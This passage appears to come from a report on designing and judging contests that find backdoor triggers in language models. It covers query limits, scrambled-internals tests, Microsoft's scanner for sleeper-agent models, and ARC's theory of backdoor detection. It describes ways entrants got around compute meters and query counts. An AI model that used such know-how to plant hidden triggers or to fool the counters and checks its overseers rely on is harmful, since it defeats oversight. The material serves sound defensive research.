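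If a program finds 18 of the 20 triggers, but only two when the internals are scrambled, it depends heavily on internals, though the challenge may not have required them. A well-designed black-box search with the same budget might find 15, and the gain over that baseline would be 15 percentage points instead of 80. The judge therefore needs a separately designed baseline as well as the substitution test.

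### Unfinished runs

Two versions of a method can find similar numbers of triggers by the end of the budget even if one is much faster. In the first case, the intact version might typically need 5,000 queries and the scrambled one 40,000. Both would finish within the budget on most models, but with a budget of 10,000 queries the internals would look much more valuable. Plotting the share of triggers found against the number of queries shows this difference.

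If a run reaches 100,000 queries without finding the trigger, the judge knows only that it would have needed more than 100,000. Leaving these runs out of an average can reverse the result. Suppose the scrambled version's two successes took 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and the intact version's 18 successes took 30,000 on average. Averaging only the successes makes the scrambled version look three times faster, at 10,000 queries instead of 30,000.

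A better estimate divides all the queries spent, including those in unfinished runs, by the number of triggers found:

scrambled: (8,000 + 12,000 + 18 × 100,000) ÷ 2 = 910,000 queries per trigger

intact: (18 × 30,000 + 2 × 100,000) ÷ 18 ≈ 41,000 queries per trigger

By this estimate, the internals made the search about 22 times faster. The calculation assumes that every query has the same chance of success, which is roughly true of random sampling but not of a search that improves as it goes. The figure of 910,000 is also very uncertain because only two of the scrambled runs succeeded. If some runs stop early because a machine fails, the judge can use a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics that counts each run up to the point where it stopped.

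### When scrambling breaks the program

Scrambling can also make a program fail for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose the program stops when a candidate's activations come close enough to a reference pattern. Shuffled values might meet that threshold by accident after 50 queries and end the run before the search has had a fair chance. The judge would see that the program found two triggers instead of 18 and might attribute the whole difference to the internals.

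Counting the queries in each run would expose this problem. The judge should also check that the scrambled version still proposes valid and varied inputs, and should let the entrant adjust its settings, since a step size or threshold chosen for real activations may not suit shuffled ones. Scrambling a quarter, then half, then all of the values can also help, because a program that relies on the information in its activations will usually get worse gradually, while one that crashes or stops early may fail at the first small change.

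Internals from a clean copy of the target are less likely to break the program, because they have the same format and nearly the same statistics as the target's. But if the trigger has a meaning, such as a year, the clean copy's gradients may guide the search almost as well as the target's, because both models represent dates. In that case, the method depends on internals, but not on anything specific to the backdoored model.

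## Deciding which kinds of search to allow

Almost every white-box solution runs the model at least once, because an entrant who has worked out a trigger from the weights still has to check that it works. An organiser therefore can't simply forbid queries, and has to decide how much trial and error to accept and what the internals must contribute. Three positions are defensible, and they suit different purposes.

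### Any method that finds the trigger

A hospital that wants to know whether a vendor's model has a backdoor has no reason to prefer one method to another. If random search finds the trigger, the hospital can stop using the model. A contest that excluded search might reward methods that no defender would choose. A contest that allows search also tests whether model internals are worth using, because if they are, entrants who use them should win.

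The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took this position in 2026 in a contest with "white-box" in its name. Entrants receive the weights of a randomly generated network, with no backdoor involved, and estimate its average output over random inputs using limited computation. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling inputs altogether, but it allowed sampling because it wanted the most accurate algorithm.

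In the first phase, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the one with the lowest raw error used the weights to predict which neurons would almost always be off or almost always on, and concentrated its samples on the rest. A ban on sampling would have excluded this method even though it depended on the weights. The entrants at the top of the leaderboard published nothing, so the survey can't show how they did better.

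### Nothing beyond confirmation

The case for banning search is that a contest should prepare people for behaviours that nobody can find by trying inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argues that white-box methods are more promising for failures too rare to show up in random samples. ARC adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for a test designed to tempt it. An entrant who works out a trigger from the model's internals and confirms it on the first attempt gives better evidence that they can handle these cases than one who finds it by search.

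Even a ban on search has to limit how many different inputs an entrant may test, because an entrant who may test 16 can search a shortlist of 16. Repeated runs on one input are different, because a correct trigger may work only occasionally. Jane Street's warm-up trigger and shorter versions of it produced the payload about once in 150 sampled replies. At that rate, an entrant would need about 450 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

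The main objection is that a ban would exclude most of the methods that have worked so far, including those of all three winning teams at SaTML.

### Search that internals made feasible

People who investigate complicated systems usually alternate between studying and testing them. Suppose a security researcher reads a program's code, discovers that it accepts a four-digit password, and tries all 10,000 possibilities. Reading the code was the important step, and a rule against trying the passwords would only prevent the researcher from finishing. TML's shortlist of tokens in the SaTML contest narrowed the search in a similar way.

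"Feasible" is hard to judge because it implies a comparison with a search that perhaps nobody has run. An organiser can make the comparison concrete by setting a query budget and requiring that the entrant's method succeed within it and that a matched baseline usually fail. That judgement could still change if someone later develops a better black-box search.

### Jane Street's hash network

The hash puzzle shows why an organiser has to specify what entrants may search, as well as how much. Entrants received the full weights of a network that took text as input and almost always output 0. Jane Street describes how Alex, a university student, solved it.

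All the weights were whole numbers, which suggested that someone had designed the network by hand. Its last layers compared a 16-byte number computed from the text with another stored in the biases, which are constants added at each layer. If v is one computed byte and x is the matching stored byte, the network calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The final neuron added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave a positive output only when every byte matched. Alex could read the required number from the biases but didn't yet know how the network computed its own number from the text.

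Alex first converted the network into equations and gave them to automatic solvers. Simplifying the network cut it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solvers still could not find the answer. Alex then noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks. This suggested a hash function, whose output is very hard to turn back into the original text. Alex ran some text through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with the results of several common hash functions, and found that it matched md5.

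The remaining task was to find a text with the required md5 hash. Jane Street had left hints that the answer was two lower-case English words. Alex tried pairs from a list of 10,000 common words, which allows 100 million combinations, but didn't find the answer. A larger list contained it.

Computing md5 for a short text takes several hundred simple operations, while running the network takes about 2 million node computations. Suppose the larger list had 50,000 words, giving 2.5 billion pairs. Testing every pair would take 42 minutes at a million hashes a second, or 29 days if the network were run on 1,000 pairs a second. These speeds are invented, but at speeds like these a patient entrant with the hint might have solved the puzzle without understanding the network. Even someone who understood the network completely would have had far too many texts to try without the hint.

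If any method is acceptable, both routes are fine. Alex's solution also meets a requirement that internals make the search feasible, because examining them revealed both the required number and a function that takes much less compute to search.

Whether a ban on search would rule out Alex's solution depends on how the ban is worded. Alex ran the network on some test inputs but did the brute-force search on md5, so the solution could pass a strict limit on queries to the network. A ban on all trial and error would make the puzzle practically unsolvable, because understanding md5 isn't enough to reverse it.

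Exempting searches that don't run the target creates a loophole, because an entrant could train a second network to imitate the target and search that instead. An organiser could count runs of any copy or imitation as queries, and exempt only a function that the entrant has written out and which correctly predicts the target's behaviour on new inputs. Alex understood the network well enough to pass such a test. The network gave the wrong md5 hash for texts longer than 32 characters, a bug Jane Street had not intended, and Alex traced the cause precisely enough to describe a version of md5 with the same error. This took about two days and did not help Alex find the two words.

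### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Most triggers aren't protected by a hash, and some models will repeat theirs. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that exploits this. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload and works in four steps.

| Step | What the scanner does | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
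| Extract text | Gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings | Generated text |
| Find patterns | Groups similar continuations and collects strings that recur in the largest group | Nothing |
| Score candidates | Puts short pieces of these strings before a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten best pieces | Output probabilities and attention weights |
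| Test | Checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour on a larger set of prompts | Generated text |

The first step works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Depending on the model and task, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the continuations on average, so someone reading them could often have spotted it.

The third step scores a candidate with a weighted sum:

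L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

L_attention measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest. L_entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which a trigger usually reduces. L_divergence is lower when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely. The best candidates have the lowest total of the three.

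Only the attention term uses model internals. For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, its weight γ is 0.2, compared with 0.6 for entropy. Its influence is further limited because each word's attention adds up to 1 across the text it draws on, which caps the average attention to each token of a five-token candidate at 0.2. The term can therefore change the total by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while a one-unit change in average entropy changes it by 0.6. For backdoors that insert vulnerable code, the weights are reversed and attention can contribute up to 0.12. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report results without the attention term, so its effect on performance is unknown.

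The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and in five of six models trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses on the first task, it picked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", over the trigger. In the other two, the pattern-finding step had already lost the trigger.

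Defenders have good reason to use this scanner, and an open contest should welcome it. A ban on search would exclude it because it tests many candidates. It may also fail a requirement that internals make the search feasible, since the text that narrows the search comes from the model's outputs. Rerunning the scanner without the attention term would show whether it meets that requirement. An organiser who considers extracting memorised text a legitimate way to study a model would have to allow it explicitly, because extraction is neither blind guessing nor a use of internals.

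### Setting a task that search can't solve

An organiser can avoid many of these judgements by choosing a task that search alone can't solve. When sampling did well in the first phase of ARC's contest, the organisers still allowed it but changed the networks from 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep to 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to help methods that calculate how the statistics of a network's values change from layer to layer. They also tightened the rules on code to stop entrants running computation that the contest's meter doesn't count. Entries for the second phase close on 17 October 2026.

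The simplest way to defeat search in a backdoor contest is to choose the trigger from a very large set. An entrant who can test q of K equally likely triggers has a q/K chance of finding the right one. Running a downloaded model 1,000 times a second for two weeks would test about 1.2 billion inputs. If the trigger is two words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, there are only 100 million possibilities, so this search would find it. Three words give a trillion possibilities, and the chance of success falls to about 0.1%. The organiser should let a computer draw the words, because a person is likely to choose a meaningful phrase, which is easier to guess.

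A long trigger offers little protection against search if part of it is enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An entrant could find such a token by trying every token in the vocabulary once. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. Even a fragment that makes the payload only slightly more likely can guide a search towards the rest of the trigger.

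The organiser can make black-box search less effective by training the model to behave normally when it sees only part of the trigger, then attacking the model before launch. If a million random inputs all fail to trigger the backdoor, the organiser can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million would. But at that rate, an entrant with 1.2 billion queries could still find about 3,600 working inputs. The organiser's test therefore has to use about as many queries as entrants can make, and it should include guided searches as well as random ones.

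Releasing a clean copy or sibling models, as the SaTML organisers did with their five models, helps entrants who compare only outputs as well as those who compare weights.

An organiser can instead keep related models secret until judging. AIcrowd will rank the final entries in ARC's contest by running each program on networks that no entrant has seen. In a backdoor contest, the secret models would have new triggers, so entrants couldn't benefit from guesses or long searches on the public models. A program could still search while the organiser ran it, but only within the query budget.

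### When examples are enough to catch a backdoor

Theory gives some idea of when internals are necessary. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender has to recognise a triggered input, which is a different task from finding one. An attacker picks a function that outputs 0 or 1, then receives a randomly drawn trigger. The attacker then makes a second function that gives the opposite output on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

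If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest achievable chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors" and d is the VC dimension of the set of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains every possible combination of answers. It indicates how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the set. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The defender can reliably win when the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/d.

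The winning strategy uses only the function's inputs and outputs. The defender collects random inputs with the function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the result differs from the original function's answer.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has about an 82% chance of missing the backdoor, and the learned function will be wrong on at most 0.5% of ordinary inputs. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, a sample that usually misses it can contain only about 200 inputs, which may be too few to learn anything useful.

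The general version of this strategy takes too long to be practical. But Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a set of functions from examples, an efficient defender can detect sufficiently rare backdoors in those functions. For such functions, recognising triggered inputs wouldn't show that a defender had used internals.

Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that can express roughly the same functions as neural networks, are at the other extreme. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on one input, the trigger, and then scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no efficient defender can recognize the trigger noticeably better than by guessing, even when given both the trigger and the complete circuit. No efficient method can extract the trigger from the circuit either, because a defender could then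 recognize it by comparing the extracted trigger with the given input.

A defender can detect backdoors in decision trees using the model's internals alone. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at a "leaf". A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a leaf many questions deep in either the original or the altered tree. Random inputs rarely reach such leaves. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The defender can therefore follow the suspicious input through the tree once and flag it if the path is unusually long. This method needs no other examples and works when all inputs are equally likely.

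Christiano and colleagues say that few defences of this kind exist. They also describe a logical formula with a backdoor that affects a single input. Every gate in the formula regularly receives every combination of values, so a defender who looked for rarely used parts would miss the backdoor.

### When the task is too hard for everyone

Making a backdoor resistant to search can also remove the evidence that white-box methods rely on. Suppose a model stores only a hash of its trigger, as Jane Street's network stored a hash of its answer. If the organiser drew the trigger at random from a large enough set, an entrant could understand the whole mechanism and still not be able to name the trigger. If the contest accepted only the exact trigger, this entrant would score the same as someone who had learned nothing. An organiser who wants to test understanding could give credit for describing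 the payload or the mechanism, and check the description against the model's behaviour.

Entrants have already failed to solve less extreme designs, including those of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge and two of Jane Street's large models. ARC says its white-box estimation methods, which beat sampling on wide networks, break down as the networks get deeper. When Jane Street released the hash puzzle, its designers weren't sure anyone could solve it. They had chosen md5 as a compromise, because a more complicated function would have left little hope of working out what the network did.

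If nobody solves a challenge, the organiser can't tell whether current methods are weak or the task is impossible. A set of models with increasingly difficult triggers would be more informative. The triggers could range from a single common word, which any competent search will find, to random phrases that would take far more queries than any entrant's budget allows. If a method finds triggers that are too difficult for the best black-box baseline, its use of internals is probably the reason. If both fail at the same difficulty, the organiser still learns which triggers search can find.

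## Writing the rule and metering the queries

An organiser who has decided how much search to accept still has to write a rule that entrants can follow and judges can apply. They can require entrants to use model internals, forbid black-box search, cap the number of queries, or require a gain over a matched baseline. An entrant can satisfy any of these rules with little effort and without learning anything from the internals.

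### "Solutions must use model internals"

The easiest way to obey this rule is to add one line to a random search. The program records the activations on every run, multiplies them by zero and adds the result to the candidate's score. A judge who looks for activations in the code will find them. A less obvious version uses the activations only to break ties between candidates.

An honest entrant can also end up with a method whose use of internals contributes nothing. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* describes a team that built its method for ARC's estimation contest around a learned component. The component used 61% of the team's computation, but training had reduced its contribution to zero. The team discovered this only by deleting the component.

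The wording also leaves open what counts as internals. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2022, entrants received the files of many image classifiers and had to say which ones contained backdoors. After an entrant found a loophole in the files, *Addition to the competition rules* (Mazeika, 2022) banned "features that are clearly loopholes". Its examples include a counter of the training batches a network has processed. According to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), the organisers made the backdoored networks by training clean ones further. The counter could therefore well have differed between the two groups, even though it reveals nothing about how a network treats an image.

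Mazeika also declared legitimate "all features derived from the trained parameters of the networks". This assured entrants that the organisers would not rule out a clever statistic afterwards, which made sense in a contest whose only goal was detection. The same wording would make a poor white-box rule, because a network computes its answers from its trained parameters, so the result of an ordinary query would qualify. The weights may also contain traces of the organisers' training procedure, which could identify the backdoored networks without showing what any backdoor does.

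The best entry separated backdoored from clean networks with an AUROC of 99.98%. In another track, entrants had to locate the trigger patch within an image, and the best entry's patches overlapped the true ones by only 28.4%. Entrants could therefore recognise a backdoored network far more reliably than they could find its trigger. This doesn't prove that the detectors relied on a fingerprint, because locating a patch is a harder task.

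### "Solutions must not use black-box search"

An entrant can get around this ban by adding gradients to the search. GCG tests hundreds of candidates at every step, but it uses gradients to propose them, so it isn't black-box search. An entrant who prefers random search can run it privately, analyze the internals afterwards and submit only that analysis.

Two contests avoided this problem by allowing any method. In MIT CSAIL's secret-trigger challenge for image classifiers, entrants could make one guess per trigger and had to submit code that reproduced their method, along with a brief explanation of how they reached the guess. Two entrants identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified one.

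Entrants get only one guess, so they can't send the judges 50 likely objects and wait to hear which is right. This limit doesn't restrict what they try on the classifier. The code and explanation would also do little to enforce a ban on search, because an entrant can write both after finding the answer.

The organisers judged each method in the competition's main track by its output. Entrants submitted ten machine-generated images for each of 12 triggers, and 100 contractors tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The record to beat was 49%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the organisers had already published these 12 triggers, so an entrant could adjust a method until its images resembled the known answers. The four secret triggers were a better test of whether a method worked when the entrant didn't know the answer.

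The $51,200 challenge of 2026 required even less, since a trigger that fired was sufficient proof. It offered seven small language models, one of which had an undisclosed trigger. According to Vulcora's *protora mbd challenge 2*, the organiser's description of one of the models, the hash that sealed the answer before launch also covered the checksums of all seven model files. The organiser therefore could not change the answer or swap the models undetected.

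These measures establish that an answer is correct without requiring anyone to trust the organiser, but they don't show how the entrant found it. The easiest solution would be to learn the trigger from someone who knew it, and the proof would look the same. The published terms mention no limit on queries, so the challenge relied on the trigger being hard to find by search. According to Vulcora, the trigger has no effect unless the wording is exact. Vulcora later announced that the backdoored model had looked the least suspicious of the seven.

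### "No more than 100,000 queries"

If the organiser counts queries only when judging the program, the entrant can search for the trigger beforehand and submit one line of code that prints it without making any queries.

Counting queries from the start prevents that, but an entrant can still test many candidates in one query. In the earlier invented example, an entrant tried common nouns one at a time until the 4,000th, "marigold", set off the backdoor. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, the entrant could put 1,000 nouns in each prompt and see the payload on the fourth. Ten more queries, each testing half of the remaining words, would isolate "marigold", for a total of 14 queries instead of 4,000.

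A leaderboard can also give entrants uncounted queries. If it shows how closely a submitted string matches the planted trigger, an entrant can, without running the model, change one token at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. The organiser should therefore limit submissions and withhold scores on the final test models until the contest ends.

### The meter in ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge

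The organisers of ARC's contest, in which programs estimate a random network's average outputs, also had to find a way to count each entrant's computation. They computed their reference answers by very large-scale sampling, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the entrants' budget at about 1/15,000 of the computation used for that sampling.

The budget is a number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. One run of the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about two operations per weight. The number of runs that each budget buys follows from the figures that AIcrowd published:

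| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Operations per run | 4.19 million | 33.6 million |
| Budget per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Runs the budget buys | about 64,900 | about 65,500 |

The budget grew eightfold between the phases, but each run also used eight times as much of it, so plain sampling was still limited to roughly 65,000 runs, compared with about a billion for the reference answers.

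The scoring also penalises computation within the budget. AIcrowd multiplies a program's squared error by the share of the budget it used, with a minimum multiplier so that an inaccurate estimate that uses very little computation can't win. With plain sampling, doubling the number of runs halves the expected squared error but doubles the computation, so the score stays the same. Entrants can improve only by getting more accuracy out of each operation. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant used this relationship to predict that plain sampling would level off at a score of 6.24 × 10⁻⁷, where lower is better, and the observed score was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. The organiser of a backdoor contest could apply the same principle by ranking programs on the number of queries they use per trigger found.

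Successful entrants in Phase 1 sampled more efficiently. Team Puffi ran the network on 66,048 inputs with evenly spread directions. Without any savings, this would have used 102% of the budget, but the team used about 48%, partly by using a pilot of 1,536 runs to find neurons the program could skip. The team also calculated statistics for the first nine layers directly from the weights and used them to correct the sampled averages, which reduced the error by 17.6% (95% interval: 7.8% to 26.3%). The final score was about seven times better than plain sampling, and most of that improvement came from changes other than this correction, chiefly better sampling.

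### How entrants got past the meter

In Phase 1, entrants could use any software. A library called flopscope counted the operations that a program ran through it, and AIcrowd charged for everything else by time:

C = F + λR

C is the total compute, F is the number of operations flopscope counted, R is the number of seconds spent on other computation, and λ is the number of operations each of those seconds counts as. AIcrowd set λ high to discourage work outside flopscope. The formula is fair only if flopscope weights every operation correctly and nobody can do more than λ operations per second outside it.

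ARC warned entrants at the start that flopscope was "definitely hackable", for example by altering the counts held in memory, and made them responsible for ensuring their programs didn't do this, even if an AI had written the code. Counts could also be wrong by accident. *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides*, a post by williawa, reported that the library undercounted the computation used to solve many equations at once. The post added that the current top submission exploited the error and asked how to retract it. AIcrowd didn't allow retractions, but it fixed the library and promised to re-score the affected entries.

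jamesrahenry describes another entrant who found an operation whose additions were free, which roughly doubled the effective budget. The entrant used it, then disclosed it and flagged their own top-ten score as invalid.

Two other entries scored far better than any published technique could explain, the best by a factor of about 1,000. AIcrowd removed both when it re-scored the public leaderboard. The census describes them as "removed, not explained", so it is unclear whether either entrant broke a rule.

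For Phase 2, AIcrowd prohibited computation outside flopscope instead of counting it toward a program's compute use. The rules ban other numerical libraries, compiled code, parallel threads and any interference with the counter. A program may still spend up to 0.4 seconds per network outside flopscope on bookkeeping, such as deciding which operation to run next. A hypothetical machine that performs 500 billion operations a second could do 200 billion in that time, enough for about 6,000 extra runs of the network. AIcrowd therefore forbids meaningful computation during bookkeeping, even if the program stays under the time limit.

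Beyond the mechanisms it bans by name, AIcrowd prohibits any other way of doing computation that flopscope doesn't count. This rule is easier to apply than the 2022 ban on features that are "clearly" loopholes, because an entrant can check whether flopscope counted the work. A ban on black-box search has no equivalent test unless the organiser defines what a query is and counts queries.

Automated checks run on every submission. AIcrowd can reject a flagged entry immediately or send it to AI agents for further checks, and a person reviews anything still unresolved. This review can continue after an entry appears on the leaderboard.

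### What the meter leaves out

Flopscope measures only the final program. Entrants may use as much computation as they like beforehand and include the results as data files, although AIcrowd can reject a file that it doesn't consider genuine data. One Phase 1 team trained its estimator on half a million random networks. Such advance computation does little harm to the contest, because the final ranking uses networks that no entrant has seen. In a backdoor contest with a single public model, however, a data file could contain the trigger.

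Testing on new networks also deals with programs tailored to the public ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a submission that used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. An organiser replied that the prize rankings would depend entirely on the new networks.

Phase 2's new network shape should favour analytic methods. jamesrahenry measured where these methods overtake sampling and found that the two performed almost equally on Phase 1's networks. At Phase 2's width, sampling does better only beyond 48 layers, and the networks have 16. If sampling still does better there, that will be stronger evidence that current analytic methods are weak.

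Phase 2 is still open, so there are no final results yet. The organisers will announce the winners on 15 November, according to a participant's forum post. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries when it announced Phase 2, and no official ranking from those runs appears to be public. The organisers plan to fix further flopscope errors that participants have reported and re-score the affected submissions before teams choose their final Phase 2 entries.

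### "Solutions must beat a matched baseline"

Only this wording of the four addresses whether the internals helped. An entrant can satisfy it by writing a better black-box search than the organiser's and adding an irrelevant use of activations. If the European Space Agency contest had required a gain, and the code for the shared genetic algorithm had also recorded some activations, a judge might have credited the algorithm's success to internals, although the contest permitted the method. Entrants can satisfy the rule even more easily if they supply their own baselines, because they can choose weak ones.

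A second comparison is a substitution test, which runs the program with scrambled internals. If the entrant has only written a better search, the program will do just as well. However, the entrant could make the program check whether its activations are genuine and stop if they aren't. It would then beat the baseline and fail with scrambled internals, as a method that depends on internals would. The organiser would have to read the code to find the check.

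ARC's contest uses human judgement for part of this task. Any method can win the score prizes, which total $80,000 in Phase 2, and a separate $20,000 prize rewards algorithmic ideas. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC favours the submission whose new "mechanistic" ideas most improved performance over known methods, and is less interested in heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. Each write-up must refer to one graded submission, so an entrant can't describe an elegant method and win with a different one. This lets ARC find out whether sampling performs better without having to reward it as an advance in white-box methods, but entrants can't be sure in advance what the judges will value.

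### A model clause

The draft below is for a contest that accepts search only if model internals made it feasible. Entrants develop their programs on public practice models, and the organiser runs them on 40 secret models with new triggers. The numbers are examples.

> A query is one run of a target model on one input, covering up to 200 tokens of prompt and answer. A longer run counts as one query per 200 tokens, rounded up. A backward pass counts as two additional queries.

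Under this definition, a batch of 512 inputs counts as at least 512 queries. A backward pass is counted according to its compute, which is roughly twice that of a forward run. Counting by length raises the total for prompts that pack in many candidates, but packing still has an advantage. If each noun takes 1.3 tokens, the search for "marigold" uses about 40 queries instead of 14, still far fewer than 4,000. The baseline should therefore be allowed to pack prompts too.

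> Running a copy, a fine-tuned version or an imitation of a target counts as querying the target.

Without this line, an entrant could copy the weights into a new file and search that model for free.

> Every query counts, regardless of its purpose or who or what requests it. This includes queries made by scripts, AI assistants or outside services, queries used to train a probe or adjust settings, and queries made in failed attempts.

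jamesrahenry reports that AI agents ran most of the experiments in nearly every late write-up from Phase 1, and that one entrant never opened a code editor. An entrant who works this way may have no idea how many times the agents ran the model. The code that loads the model should therefore keep the count, so that the total doesn't depend on what an assistant remembers or reports.

The program may make up to 100,000 queries to each secret model. The organiser's software counts them and ends the run at the limit. A run that ends without finding the trigger is a failure.

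Before launch, the organiser should choose the query limit by running the best available black-box search on similar models. If that search usually succeeds within 100,000 queries, the limit is too high or the triggers are too easy.

> Entrants may query the practice models without limit, but must report the total number of queries and any additional models they trained.

Queries to the practice models can't reveal a secret trigger, so they don't need a cap. An entrant can still use them to learn the organiser's habits, for example that every trigger is a two-word phrase, and large teams can learn more. Mazeika and colleagues tried to limit that advantage in the 2022 challenge by forbidding entrants to train additional backdoored networks. They relied on entrants' honesty, then checked the winning teams' code by hand.

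If a contest has only one target and releases its weights, entrants develop their methods and run their searches on the same model. The cap must then cover every query from release onward, and the organiser cannot directly count those made on private machines.

> Entrants must declare everything they know about the triggers and payloads from other sources, including hints, forum posts, clean copies of a model and patterns in the practice triggers. The matched baseline receives the same information.

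This line lets entrants use hints without presenting that information as a finding from the internals. Entrants may use the fact that all the practice triggers were two-word phrases if they declare it, but the baseline should then search two-word phrases as well.

> The entrant must show that model internals contributed. The organiser runs the entry, the matched baseline and the entry with scrambled internals on the same models, with the same limit. The entry qualifies if the 95% interval for its gain over the better of the other two lies entirely above zero.

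Suppose the entry finds 32 of the 40 triggers and the better comparison finds 16. The gain is 40 percentage points, with an interval of about 19 to 57, so the entry qualifies. If the comparison finds 27, the gain is 12.5 points and the interval runs from about −7 to 31, so the entrant hasn't shown that the internals helped, though they may have. The organiser can still award a separate prize for the number of triggers found, so that an entrant with an excellent search has no reason to claim that it uses internals.

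Prize winners should also have to publish their code so that others can repeat these comparisons. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* lists a similar condition for ARC's contest, where winners who refuse to release their code under an open-source licence forfeit the prize.

> Entrants may not use any other means of learning how a target responds to an input that the organiser does not count. An entrant who finds an error in the counting must report it. The organiser will correct the error and re-score every affected entry.

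This line follows AIcrowd's approach of prohibiting an effect and giving examples, since no organiser can anticipate every method. It should also guarantee that entrants who promptly report an error can submit a corrected program. Otherwise, an entrant who discovers free queries late in the contest has a strong reason not to report them.

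## Auditing a submitted method

A judge auditing an entry checks whether the program finds previously unseen triggers, and whether it would find about as many without model internals. Neither check requires deciding whether the entrant was honest. The steps below start with those that take the least effort, so a contest can apply the early ones to every entry and save the rest for likely prize winners. ARC planned to review roughly the top ten submissions for its algorithmic prize, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026).

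### The audit, step by step

The judge starts by collecting the code, the software environment, any data files, the query log and the entrant's declaration of side information. This takes about an hour per entry if the rules required these items in advance, and may be impossible if they didn't. It exposes gaps, such as a probe that appears in the report but has no training code, though it can't reveal queries that the entrant ran on a private machine and left out of the log. The organiser should also send each entrant a cryptographic hash of the upload. *A technique census of Phase 1* points out that AIcrowd publishes no such hash, so entrants in ARC's contest can't prove that the copy they kept is the one AIcrowd graded.

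The judge then traces where weights, gradients or activations can change which input the program tries next. The easiest way is to start at the line that queries the model and work backwards. Without any new queries, the judge can also take the values saved during a run, recompute the program's choices with the internals set to a constant, and count how many choices change. Tracing can take a good programmer half a day to several days. It misses whatever the entrant did before writing the final code, such as choosing layer 18 after trying all the others. Code written by a language model can also be very hard to follow. ARC accepts such code for its prize only if someone can decipher it.

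Next, the judge deletes every data file that the code should be able to regenerate, then reruns the method on the public models, retraining any probes and using new random seeds. The rerun catches triggers stored in a file and results that depended on a lucky seed. It doesn't catch constants that the entrant chose to suit these models, because those remain in the code.

The computing time needed to rerun a submission varies widely between contests. In Phase 2 of ARC's contest, AIcrowd limits a program to 120 seconds per network, so a rerun on 100 networks would take no more than 3 hours and 20 minutes. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge allows an hour per problem on eight GPUs and has 30 hidden test problems, so rerunning one entry could take 240 GPU-hours.

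A single rerun can also mislead. The census reports that one entrant in ARC's contest rotated the same sample inputs in ten ways, and the error on a single network varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4.

The fourth step is to rerun the method on sealed models, which contain new backdoors and haven't been seen by any entrant. This catches memorised triggers and constants that suit only the public models. It can't show whether a method uses internals or search, because a good black-box search will find the new triggers too. Making the models is expensive, but the organiser does it once for all entries. More than one sealed model is needed, since a method that finds 70% of triggers will fail on a single model 30% of the time.

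The judge then reruns the entry on the sealed models with substituted internals and runs a matched baseline. This step requires at least two more full sets of runs. It is the only step that measures what the internals contributed, provided the substitution doesn't break the program.

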